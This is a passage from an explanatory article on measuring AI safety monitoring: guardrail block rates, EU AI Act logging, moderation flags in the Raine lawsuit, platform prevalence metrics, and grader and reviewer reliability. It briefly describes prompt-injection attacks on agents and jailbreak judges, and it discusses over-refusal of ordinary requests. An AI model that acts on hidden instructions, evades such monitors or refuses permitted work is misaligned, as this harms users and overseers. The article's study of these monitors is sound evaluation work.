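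Suppose business customers with such contracts receive a fifth of the support assistant's responses. The retailer keeps the text of 1 in 100 of the other passed responses, and deletes a quarter of those texts before a reviewer reads them. The table shows the combined effect of these choices, assuming that the 400 misses are spread evenly.

| Stage | Passed responses left | Misses expected among them |
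|---|---|---|
| All passed responses | 993,410 | 400 |
| Customers whose text the retailer may keep | 794,728 | 320 |
| Text sampled at 1 in 100 | About 7,947 | 3.2 |
| Text still there when a reviewer looks | About 5,960 | 2.4 |

The retailer can use the recorded probabilities to correct for the sampling, which causes most of the reduction, but not for the missing business customers. Estimates from this sample therefore describe only the other four-fifths of the traffic, and the retailer should say so whenever it publishes them.

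Deleting a customer's text from a record also changes the record's digest, so the hash chain no longer matches. The retailer can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its digest in the chain, which still matches after the text is deleted. Short text can be guessed from its digest, though. If the text is a phone number, for example, anyone with the digest can hash every possible number until one matches. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete the two together.

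A court can override a deletion schedule. In copyright suits against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to remove. The continuing obligation ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, and that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved data. An order like this can therefore preserve evidence for a lawsuit without giving safety reviewers more text to review.

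### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking exams and controlling borders, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides these logging duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

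| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
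| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

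Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These five articles would ordinarily not cover a support assistant that answers questions about batteries, but they would apply if the retailer used a similar system to rank job applicants. Where data-protection law requires otherwise, it overrides the six-month minimum.

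Article 12 covers events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It doesn't expressly require other providers to store the full text of conversations, so a company might keep decisions and versions for six months and delete the text sooner. None of the five articles specifies a reconciliation or a hash chain, so a log could meet the retention requirement and still give an outsider little reason to trust it.

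Technical standards could fill in such details. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. At the NIST workshops that year, a participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Rao and colleagues cite López-Dávila's finding that the ISO standards he assessed and the AI Act differ on what counts as an AI system.

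### Moderation flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Lawyers are already using outcome records in litigation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyers rely partly on scores from OpenAI's moderation technology, which estimates the probability that a message or image belongs to a category such as self-harm.

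The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for Adam's parents, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed the means of suicide, allegedly scored 0%. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

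These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the parents' conclusion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes a court filing in which the company argues that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

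The two sides' counts could both be correct, since the same conversations could contain 377 flagged messages and more than 100 suggestions to seek help. A court would need the complete exchange, in order, to see how the chatbot responded to the flagged messages. Excerpts chosen by either side could mislead the court.

On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other suits. OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned, and made no finding about the flags or who was responsible for the death. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs in several of the other suits, reports in its *Case Update* that the state's Judicial Council then ordered the coordination, with San Francisco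 as the venue. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

If the alleged scores are authentic, they show that a classifier processed those messages and returned those numbers, but not when. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's systems documented Adam's condition in real time, but it attributes the 0% score for the last photograph to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. A score stored in April 2025 would be evidence of what OpenAI's systems held while he was alive, whereas a score obtained later by submitting the same photograph would show only how the tool rated it on that later date. A record with the time and the classifier's version, covered by a digest deposited with an outside party that April, would distinguish the two.

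A count of flagged messages also needs a stated threshold. According to the complaint, 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less, and counting only scores above 90% would reduce the total to 23. Even a high score is a classifier's estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as the alleged 0% for the last photograph illustrates.

The scores also don't show that a person read the messages, because software can compute and store a score without anyone looking at it. The parents allege that OpenAI was able to send messages for human review, which is different from alleging that an employee read these ones. A court would need other evidence to establish that, such as a review queue that contained the conversation or an access log showing which employee opened it and when.

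## What pass and block rates can and cannot show

Even if the retailer's log is complete and unaltered, the block rate of 0.659% doesn't measure how many harmful responses reached customers. The rate depends both on how many harmful responses the model produced and on how well the guardrail distinguished them from harmless ones.

### One equation with three unknowns

Every block is either correct or a false alarm. Correct blocks make up a share of all responses equal to the prevalence times the sensitivity. False alarms make up a share equal to the harmless part of the traffic times the fraction of it that the guardrail wrongly blocks, which is one minus the specificity. The block rate is the sum of the two:

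block rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

For the support assistant, this gives 0.002 × 0.80 + 0.998 × 0.005 = 0.00659.

The retailer observes only the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side has three unknowns, which one equation can't determine. A bigger log makes the block rate more precise but doesn't add a second equation. The table shows two situations that produce the same block rate.

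| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 27% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful responses generated | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct blocks | 1,600 | 1,620 |
| False alarms | 4,990 | 4,970 |
| Total blocks | 6,590 | 6,590 |
| Harmful responses that reach customers | 400 | 4,380 |
| Passed-harm rate | 0.04% | 0.44% |

Customers in the second world receive about eleven times as many harmful responses, yet both logs contain 6,590 blocks and 993,410 passes.

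Reading the blocked responses would barely help reviewers tell the two worlds apart. They would find that 24.3% were harmful in the first world and 24.6% in the second, a difference of 20 responses, which a few labelling mistakes could produce. To distinguish the two worlds, reviewers have to look at responses that passed.

Establishing one of the unknown quantities narrows the possibilities, but not by much. If the retailer knows that specificity is 99.5%, false alarms alone can't account for 6,590 blocks, so the model must have produced at least about 1,600 harmful responses. But there is no useful upper limit, because with a sensitivity of 5%, the same number of blocks would mean about 35,000 harmful responses, of which about 33,600 reached customers. If specificity is also unknown, there is no lower limit above zero, because a guardrail with a specificity of 99.341% would block 6,590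 responses in a week even if none were harmful. The retailer could calculate prevalence if it knew both error rates, but it needs labelled examples to estimate them.

A deployed product could plausibly have a sensitivity as low as 27%. In the benchmark tests that Uber's engineers describe in *Persona Guardrail*, the same underlying classifier had a sensitivity of anywhere from 51% to 98%, depending on the instructions they gave it. The lowest figure came from a configuration that listed only forbidden intents. It caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job, so its overall sensitivity in use would depend on the mix of traffic.

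### What the rates do show

Allow and block rates measure what the guardrail did. Uber's engineers warn that these are not error rates, but they are still useful, especially when the retailer breaks them down by rule, customer group and time.

The breakdown by rule shows how often each rule fired, and some rules have nothing to do with harm. Uber's system, for example, rejects 2.1% of production traffic because the prompts are too long. If the retailer rejected a similar share of its traffic for length and counted those rejections as blocks, they would outnumber its 6,590 content blocks by about three to one.

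Block rates also show which customers have replies blocked more often. Suppose the guardrail blocks 2% of replies to customers who write in Polish and 0.6% of replies to those who write in English. The retailer can see, without labelling any replies, that customers who write in Polish get the stock message more than three times as often. It can't tell from the rates whether the classifier handles Polish badly or the replies in Polish really were worse. Reviewers who read Polish could find out by checking a sample of the blocked replies.

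A sudden fall in the number of blocks can show that a check is down. The guardrail averages about 39 blocks an hour, so a busy hour with none almost certainly means a fault. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring (whether a system maintains consistent service) from functionality monitoring (whether it continues to work as intended). Block rates are much better suited to operational monitoring.

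Staff can use individual pass and block decisions to choose what to inspect. They might look at an account with 30 blocks in an hour, or at passed replies that scored just under the blocking threshold. They will probably find more problems there than in a random sample, so they shouldn't use the proportion of harmful replies there as an estimate for all traffic.

### Block counts as an early warning

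The best reason to watch the block count is that it takes almost no resources and a dashboard can show a jump within minutes, long before any reviewer has labelled a response.

The count can also be sensitive to changes in the number of harmful responses. If the traffic and the guardrail stay the same, chance moves the weekly total by about 81 blocks either way (one standard deviation, roughly the square root of 6,590). An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at about 6,830. Each additional harmful response adds about 0.8 blocks, so about 300 more, a 15% increase, would raise the expected count to that level. Reviewers reading passed responses at random would need a very large sample to notice the same change within a week.

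That calculation is the best case because it assumes that only the amount of harm has changed. If the retailer starts selling a popular shooting game, innocent questions about it could lower the guardrail's specificity from 99.5% to 99.4%. This would add about 1,000 false alarms a week, as many blocks as 1,250 more harmful responses would add. A jump in blocks is still worth investigating, but its size is a poor measure of the danger.

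The block rate can also fail to reveal a serious problem. A check for hate speech and threats blocks dangerous repair advice about as rarely as it blocks harmless text. If the assistant began telling 1,000 more customers a week to prise open a swollen battery, the check might block only about five more responses, too few for anyone to notice.

The number of blocks falls if the guardrail starts missing more harmful responses. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, blocks would drop to 5,790 and the number of harmful responses reaching customers would triple to 1,200. If the model instead produced half as many harmful responses, blocks would drop to almost the same number, 5,795, but only 200 harmful responses would reach customers. The retailer should therefore investigate falls in the block rate as well as rises, and not treat a fall as good news until it knows the cause.

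### Completion and refusal counts

The same reasoning applies to counts that seem to measure the model's quality. For example, the share of responses that finish normally does not show how many are correct, because an assistant that answered every question with "Please contact your nearest store" would finish normally every time. Finish reasons are more useful for spotting technical faults, such as a rise in answers that hit the size limit.

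Refusal rates are harder to interpret because a high or low rate can be good or bad. A low rate may mean that customers ask for nothing dangerous, or that the model helps with whatever they ask. A high rate may mean that the model is under attack, or that it refuses ordinary questions.

Suppose a model refuses 10,000 of the 1,000,000 requests it receives in a week, a refusal rate of 1%. In one case, 9,000 requests deserve refusal, and the model refuses 8,500 of them plus 1,500 that it should have answered. In another case, only 1,500 requests deserve refusal, and the model refuses 1,000 of them plus 9,000 that it should have answered, such as questions about how to kill a frozen process. The model answers 500 requests that it should have refused in both cases, but it needlessly refuses six times as many in the second.

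The two kinds of rate also affect each other. If an update makes the model refuse more dangerous requests, the output guardrail has fewer harmful responses to catch, and its block rate falls even though the guardrail works as well as before.

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to test on requests whose correct treatment is already known. If every request in a test set should be answered, each refusal is an error, so the refusal rate measures needless refusal. The result applies to live traffic only to the extent that the test requests resemble what customers ask.

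Uber's engineers used this method to choose the model for their guardrail, so their figures concern blocks, not a model's own refusals. The smallest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, blocked 51% of a set of an agent's most frequent legitimate queries, while the model they deployed, Qwen3-30B-A3B, approved all of them. The smaller model let through slightly fewer requests from a general set of attacks, 11% against 15%. Someone who saw only the block rates might have thought the smaller model was safer because it was stricter.

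### How social media platforms measure exposure

Social media companies have dealt with the same problem at a larger scale. YouTube began publishing counts of removed videos in 2018, and by early 2021 the total had passed 83 million. Such a count rises when people upload more videos that break the rules or when YouTube gets better at finding them.

In 2021, YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced an estimate of the share of views that come from videos violating YouTube's policies. The rate was then 0.16–0.18%. YouTube compared a video that stays up for more than a day but gets only 100 views with one that reaches thousands of people in a few hours before its removal. A removal count includes each video once, while the violative view rate gives more weight to the second.

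Meta, then called Facebook, published both kinds of figure from the start. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) lists the measures in the company's first two enforcement reports as "actioned content" (what Facebook acted on), the proactive rate and prevalence. An outside advisory group found these measures reasonable.

The proactive rate is the share of actioned content that Facebook found before a user reported it. It can easily give a false impression of coverage. If Facebook acts on 100 posts and found 97 of them itself, the rate is 97%, however many other posts it missed. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, called prevalence the most important measure and put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.05% of content viewed.

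Meta defines "prevalence" differently from the equation above, as the share of content views that showed violating content. This leaves out anything Meta removed before people saw it. The closest equivalent for the support assistant is the passed-harm rate. Meta counts views because one post may have a million viewers or none, but a support reply usually has one reader, so the retailer can count delivered responses.

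Meta says it samples views and has staff label each post as violating or not. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Groups if violations are more common there than in the main feed. It publishes a 95% range, for example 18 to 20 views of violating content in every 10,000 views. When the sample contains too few cases of a rare violation, Meta gives only an upper limit. The measure covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations.

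A chatbot operator could copy how YouTube uses a classifier to help select content for human review. Barnett (2021) explains in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* that the classifier gives each video a risk score. YouTube uses these scores to sort views into four risk groups, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet. It samples thousands of views a day across the five groups and sends the videos to human reviewers, who decide which ones are violations. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of all views.

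Barnett illustrates the method with an invented population in which 0.2% of views are violative.

| Risk group | Share of views | Violative share within group | Sampled views out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The high-risk group gets more than six times its proportional share of the sample, which makes the estimate more precise. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. But the lowest-risk group is so large that it still contains a fifth of all violative views. Similarly, if the retailer reviewed only replies with high scores, it would miss the battery reply, which scored 0.12.

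Barnett reports a violative view rate of 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Google, which owns YouTube, commissioned and paid for his assessment. He judged the method statistically sound, but he did not have the underlying data or evaluate the classifier's details or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. His margin of error therefore covers random sampling error but not systematic mistakes by reviewers.

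Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside assessment that the company's metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated under the specified criteria. The assessment is good evidence that Meta calculated the metrics as it said it did, but it doesn't show whether the criteria capture what matters to users.

The labelling may also be changing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the company was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If AI now labels some of the samples, its errors will also affect the published rates.

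Wrongly removed content needs a separate measure because these exposure figures don't count it, and the result depends heavily on the denominator. In the same March report, Meta said that wrongly removed items made up less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so roughly 9 in 100 enforcement actions were mistakes. The two figures cover different periods, but they can describe the same performance because their denominators differ. Likewise, the support assistant's 4,990 false alarms are 0.5% of its responses but 76% of its blocks.

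### What critics say of the platform measures

One criticism is that a small percentage can still mean a lot of exposure. Tech Policy Press' *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* notes that Instagram puts the prevalence of suicide and self-injury content below 0.05%, but a typical user can view thousands of items a month. At 0.05%, someone who views 4,000 items a month would see two of these on average. Integrity Institute's *Meaningful Platform Transparency* argues that the public cares less about prevalence than about how many exposures there were, how many people they affected and what caused them.

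The same objection applies to the retailer's passed-harm rate. Its 400 harmful responses might go to 400 customers or to 40 customers who each receive ten. The rate is 0.04% either way, but the second case could be much worse for the people involved. An operator that publishes a rate should also report the number of harmful responses and how many people received them.

Another criticism is that the rates depend on the rules behind the labels. Google's *Transparency Report* says that YouTube's rate will rise if its guidelines expand to cover a new type of content. Looser rules lower the rate. When Meta reported that prevalence had stayed largely unchanged after it relaxed its policies in January 2025, SMEX, a digital-rights group, objected that the company was now measuring against the relaxed standards. A post that counted as a violation in December might not count in February, even though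 users saw the same thing.

The January 2025 changes also show how removal counts can mislead. Meta cut back its automated enforcement, and the number of items it removed automatically fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Because Meta had deliberately chosen to look for less, the fall is poor evidence about how much harmful content people posted.

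The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, tried to measure the effect independently by analysing nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress over the same two periods. ASIS International reports 24,000 abusive comments before the change and 78,000 after. But the total number of comments in the study also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started to recommend more political content. The number of abusive comments therefore more than tripled, while their share of all comments rose from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

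Both figures matter because the lawmakers received more than three times as much abuse, even though a comment picked at random was only slightly more likely to be abusive. The totals are uncertain because CCDH used language models to classify the comments, with a reported accuracy of about 79% after manual checks.

Meta responded that, according to its own data, the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict the study, because Meta estimates the share of all Facebook views that are of hate speech, whereas CCDH counted several kinds of abuse in comments aimed at 100 people. Abuse of those 100 people could triple without noticeably changing the share across Facebook.

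## Where outcome labels come from and how they go wrong

YouTube and Meta can estimate exposure because people label a sample of what users saw. The support assistant's operator also needs labels and can get them from at least six sources.

| Source | What it covers | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail decision | The text of every checked response, under the guardrail's own policy | Almost nothing extra | Misses whatever its policy or training left out |
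| Grader | The stored exchange, judged against written instructions | One model call per response | Misses harm that its instructions don't mention |
| Trained reviewer | The stored exchange, judged against a written policy | Minutes of paid time per response | Misreads the task, or fills gaps in the policy with a personal view |
| User report | The reply, and sometimes what happened next | Little to collect, more to sort | Most bad replies never produce a report |
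| Appeal | A block that the user knows about | Staff time per appeal | Covers only the blocks people contest |
| Later incident | What happened to a person | Days of investigation | Comes late, is rare, and may have another cause |

The guardrail's decision is the only label available before the customer reads the reply. A grader works later, so it can use the whole stored conversation and a policy written after the event. But it checks only for what its instructions describe. In the battery example, the grader checked for a polite, specific answer, and the reply met that description.

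A reviewer can look up a fact or notice a danger that nobody listed, but large platforms often restrict this freedom. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a content-labelling model, explains that platforms give frontline reviewers nearly black-and-white policies and mostly don't allow them discretion, so that different reviewers reach the same answer. Specialist teams can consider edge cases, but they work too slowly to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions. Under such a system, a frontline reviewer with only a hate-speech policy would have to label the battery reply "harmless".

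Users know things that reviewers can't find in the log, such as whether the battery caught fire, but feedback buttons are a poor way to collect this information. In tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when the answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the answer was potentially harmful, some looked for another way to give feedback, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting. The retailer's most serious complaints may therefore be in its helpdesk system, while its feedback data is full of complaints about unhelpful answers.

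A thumbs-up doesn't mean that a reply was safe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude and found that users rated conversations more favourably when they had "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant risked distorting a person's beliefs or judgement. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so they can't show which reply the person liked.

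Appeals provide evidence about false alarms but almost none about misses, because they come from customers whose responses were blocked, and those customers can't complain about content they never saw. Suppose 50 customers contest a block and staff overturn 45 of the decisions. The retailer has found 45 false alarms, but the 90% overturn rate covers only customers who felt wronged enough to appeal. The rate for all 6,590 blocks could be quite different.

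Of the six sources, only an incident gives direct evidence of real-world harm. Even then, the reply may not have caused the burn, because the customer may have opened the battery before asking about it. A reviewer who knows about the burn may also judge the reply more harshly, so the retailer should get a label from someone who doesn't know about it.

### Circular labels

To measure its guardrail's accuracy, the retailer has to compare the guardrail's decisions with labels from another source. If it uses the decisions themselves as labels, counting every blocked output as harmful and every passed output as harmless, the guardrail will score 100% on every measure.

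A common shortcut is to review only the blocked responses and assume that everything that passed was harmless. Suppose staff review all 6,590 blocked responses and confirm that 1,600 are harmful, but another 400 harmful responses passed. The measured specificity is still accurate, at about 99.5%. But the measured sensitivity is 100% (1,600 out of 1,600), when the true figure is 80% (1,600 out of 2,000). The 400 misses aren't counted because staff didn't review the responses that passed.

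A grader that reads every response can still reintroduce the problem. If it comes from the same vendor as the guardrail, or applies the same policy, it will probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the grader correctly labels the 1,600 harmful responses that the guardrail blocked, but finds only 100 of the 400 that the guardrail missed. The guardrail's apparent sensitivity would then be 1,600 out of 1,700, or 94%.

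Medical researchers have names for these errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes incorporation bias, in which the test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it, which makes its sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. In diagnostic review bias, a doctor who knows that the first test was positive may search the results of the second more carefully for signs of disease. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that the guardrail blocked a reply may search it more carefully for harmful content.

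Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail called DonkeyRail against labels that did not depend on its method. DonkeyRail compares an AI agent's email with the records the agent has read. It raises an alert when the two are too similar, because the agent may be passing on a malicious instruction hidden in a record. Xiao labelled the emails without considering similarity, and counted an instruction as having spread only if the next two agents in the chain both carried it out.

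In 72 test chains with one model, 19 emails spread the instruction and DonkeyRail caught 11 of them. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, nearly all of which quoted a record or reused a template at the user's request. Labels based on similar wording would have hidden both kinds of error. Xiao also shows mathematically that a guardrail can rank texts perfectly by a similarity label and still rank them arbitrarily badly by their effects.

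With a second model, none of the 72 emails spread the instruction, so DonkeyRail had nothing to catch and its sensitivity in that test is undefined. Likewise, an operator whose labels contain no harmful responses can't treat the absence of misses as evidence that its guardrail works well.

### Uber's guardrail and its benchmark

Uber's *Persona Guardrail* is a subtler case because its labels and decisions come from the same document. For each agent, Uber writes an allowlist describing the requests the agent may handle and the replies it may give. A language model reads the allowlist with each user message and each final reply, and returns either "allow" or "block". The guardrail is meant to stop both attacks and harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to plan a holiday.

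Uber's engineers built a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages for four kinds of agent, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. On the 2,000 messages in the main test, the guardrail with a refined allowlist was 95.9% accurate, compared with 85.7% for a model that had only a general description of each agent. The guardrail detected 93.5% of out-of-scope requests, and the other model detected 57.3%.

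The engineers based the benchmark's labels on the same allowlists that the guardrail enforces. If the travel agent's allowlist had omitted refunds by mistake, the guardrail could block a question about a refund and the benchmark could count the block as correct. The comparison with the simpler model also favours the allowlist, since some of that model's "errors" may be disagreements about a boundary it was never given. The results are good evidence that the guardrail applies its allowlist faithfully, but weaker evidence that the allowlist describes what customers legitimately want.

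The engineers did check whether they had overfitted the allowlist to the benchmark, since they had refined it by studying the guardrail's mistakes there. When they repeated the process on separate portions of the data, the refined version still scored about 96% on messages not used in the refinement. This makes overfitting unlikely, but the labels in every portion came from the same allowlists.

For live traffic, Uber uses a better method. A stronger model judges each sampled interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. Independent adjudication then settles the cases where the two disagree and checks a sample of those where they agree. Reviewing only disagreements would miss any harmful output that both the guardrail and the judge passed, as the retailer's guardrail and grader did with the battery reply.

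Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%, but it doesn't give a sample size with these figures.

The benchmark also shows how much a result can depend on a labelling rule. It includes 180 "mixed" messages, which the main test left out. Each combines a legitimate request with one the agent should refuse, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send private data elsewhere. The guardrail blocked 166 of them (92.2%). Whether those blocks were mistakes depends on whether a mixed message should be blocked or allowed.

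| Correct treatment of mixed messages | Legitimate messages | Wrongly blocked | False-block rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1,004 | 36 | 3.6% | 95.6% |
| Allow | 1,184 | 202 | 17.1% | 88.6% |

The guardrail made the same decisions in both rows. Uber's engineers regard blocking as consistent with a strict boundary, which is reasonable for a bank. A retailer might prefer its assistant to answer the legitimate half and decline the rest, and neither row would measure that. Someone has to choose the labeling rule before seeing the results, and anyone who publishes a false-block rate should state which rule they used.

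### "Catching One in Five"

The labels in Uber's benchmark at least describe the behaviour Uber cares about. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check whose results had little connection to the problems it was supposed to find. The authors work at Lumivate, whose agent takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands. They tested the version for a Singapore coffee chain in generated conversations, which they call rounds, in English and Mandarin. Most rounds had five to nine customer messages.

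A language model graded every round on whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the service. The grader could also note a suspected bug. Separately, a release gate passed or failed each round. People then read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to other software, and recorded the defects they found.

In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In another batch, reviewers identified nine problems that recurred across several rounds. The automated system had caught two of the nine, or 22%, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%.

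The paper credits both catches to the gate. But according to the paper's round numbers, the smaller batch falls within the 100 rounds, and the gate failed none of those. The catches therefore more likely came from a separate log of low grades.

The gate missed the defects mainly because the developers had built it to fail a round only if the agent crashed or returned no response, or if the round broke a hard-coded rule. It never used the grader's scores, so even the worst possible score could not make a round fail.

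The grader also had nowhere to put many of the problems. Across all their batches, the reviewers confirmed 30 patterns.

| Kind of problem | Patterns | Category in the grader's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what "it" refers to | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by "intent" |
| Brand voice | 7 | "Brand voice" |
| Guardrails, such as asking for confirmation before ordering | 3 | None |
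| Recovering after a misunderstanding | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

The rubric had no category for half of the patterns. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. The system logged this type of failure under "brand voice".

In a set of 220 rounds, the grader wrote a suspected-bug note for 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. The system filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and the gate passed all 220 rounds. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hung and returned nothing.

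Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detected the defects but the system discarded those findings. They propose adding the missing categories and letting them fail a round. This would probably help, but the grader's notes may be less reliable than the paper implies. The grader flagged a possible bug in 57% of rounds, while two people independently labelled a sample of 80 rounds and found defects in 19% and 11%. If the two sets are comparable, most of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that failed every round with a note would reject many good conversations.

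The study is also limited to one company's product for one customer. Its generated conversations deliberately include many situations where the agent must remember earlier messages, and the gate was weakest in those situations. The counts are small, and the 23 defects rest on one analyst's review. The 0% figure is for a gate that ignored the quality scores, so it isn't an estimate of how much language-model graders miss in general.

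To avoid the same design fault, the retailer should list the kinds of harm it already knows about from complaints and reviews before relying on a grader. It should then check that the rubric has a category for each and that a bad score in that category leads to some action.

### How much the choice of grader matters

A grader with suitable instructions can still miss most of what it should find. Gao (2026) measured this in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* for graders of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers usually report the share of jailbreaks that succeed, and they usually use an automated grader to identify the successes.

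Gao took 596 responses that three people had already labelled and treated the majority label as correct. By that standard, about 270 of the responses were harmful. He then graded the same responses with a classifier trained for this task and three general chat models given a short set of instructions.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Responses flagged for every 100 that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
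| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 7 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and shows how labeling errors would change a published success rate. If a jailbreak really succeeded half the time, its measured success rate would be about 58% with the classifier and about 3% with Qwen2.5-3B.

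Precision alone would be a bad guide to choosing between these graders. Qwen2.5-3B had 89% precision but missed 94% of the harmful responses.

The three chat models are small and already old, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a leading model in 2026 would very likely do better. The results also come from a single dataset. They show that an operator has to measure a grader's sensitivity on responses that people have labelled, rather than assume it, but they don't show that chat models make bad graders.

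### When reviewers disagree

Human labels are the standard in all of these comparisons, but qualified people often disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental-health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

These percentages include agreement by chance. If two clinicians each labelled 30% of responses undesirable at random, they would still agree on 58% of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

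kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% observed agreement and 58% chance agreement, kappa would be about 0.38. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but doesn't give the figures needed to calculate the actual kappa.

The clinicians were rating difficult conversations, so they would presumably agree more often on ordinary traffic. But high raw agreement can mislead when problems are rare. The two people who labelled 80 rounds for Zhang and colleagues agreed on 90% of them, mostly because both found nothing wrong. Chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61. One flagged 15 rounds and the other 9, with 8 in common. Of the 8 rounds they disagreed about, 7 contained a real defect that one of them had missed.

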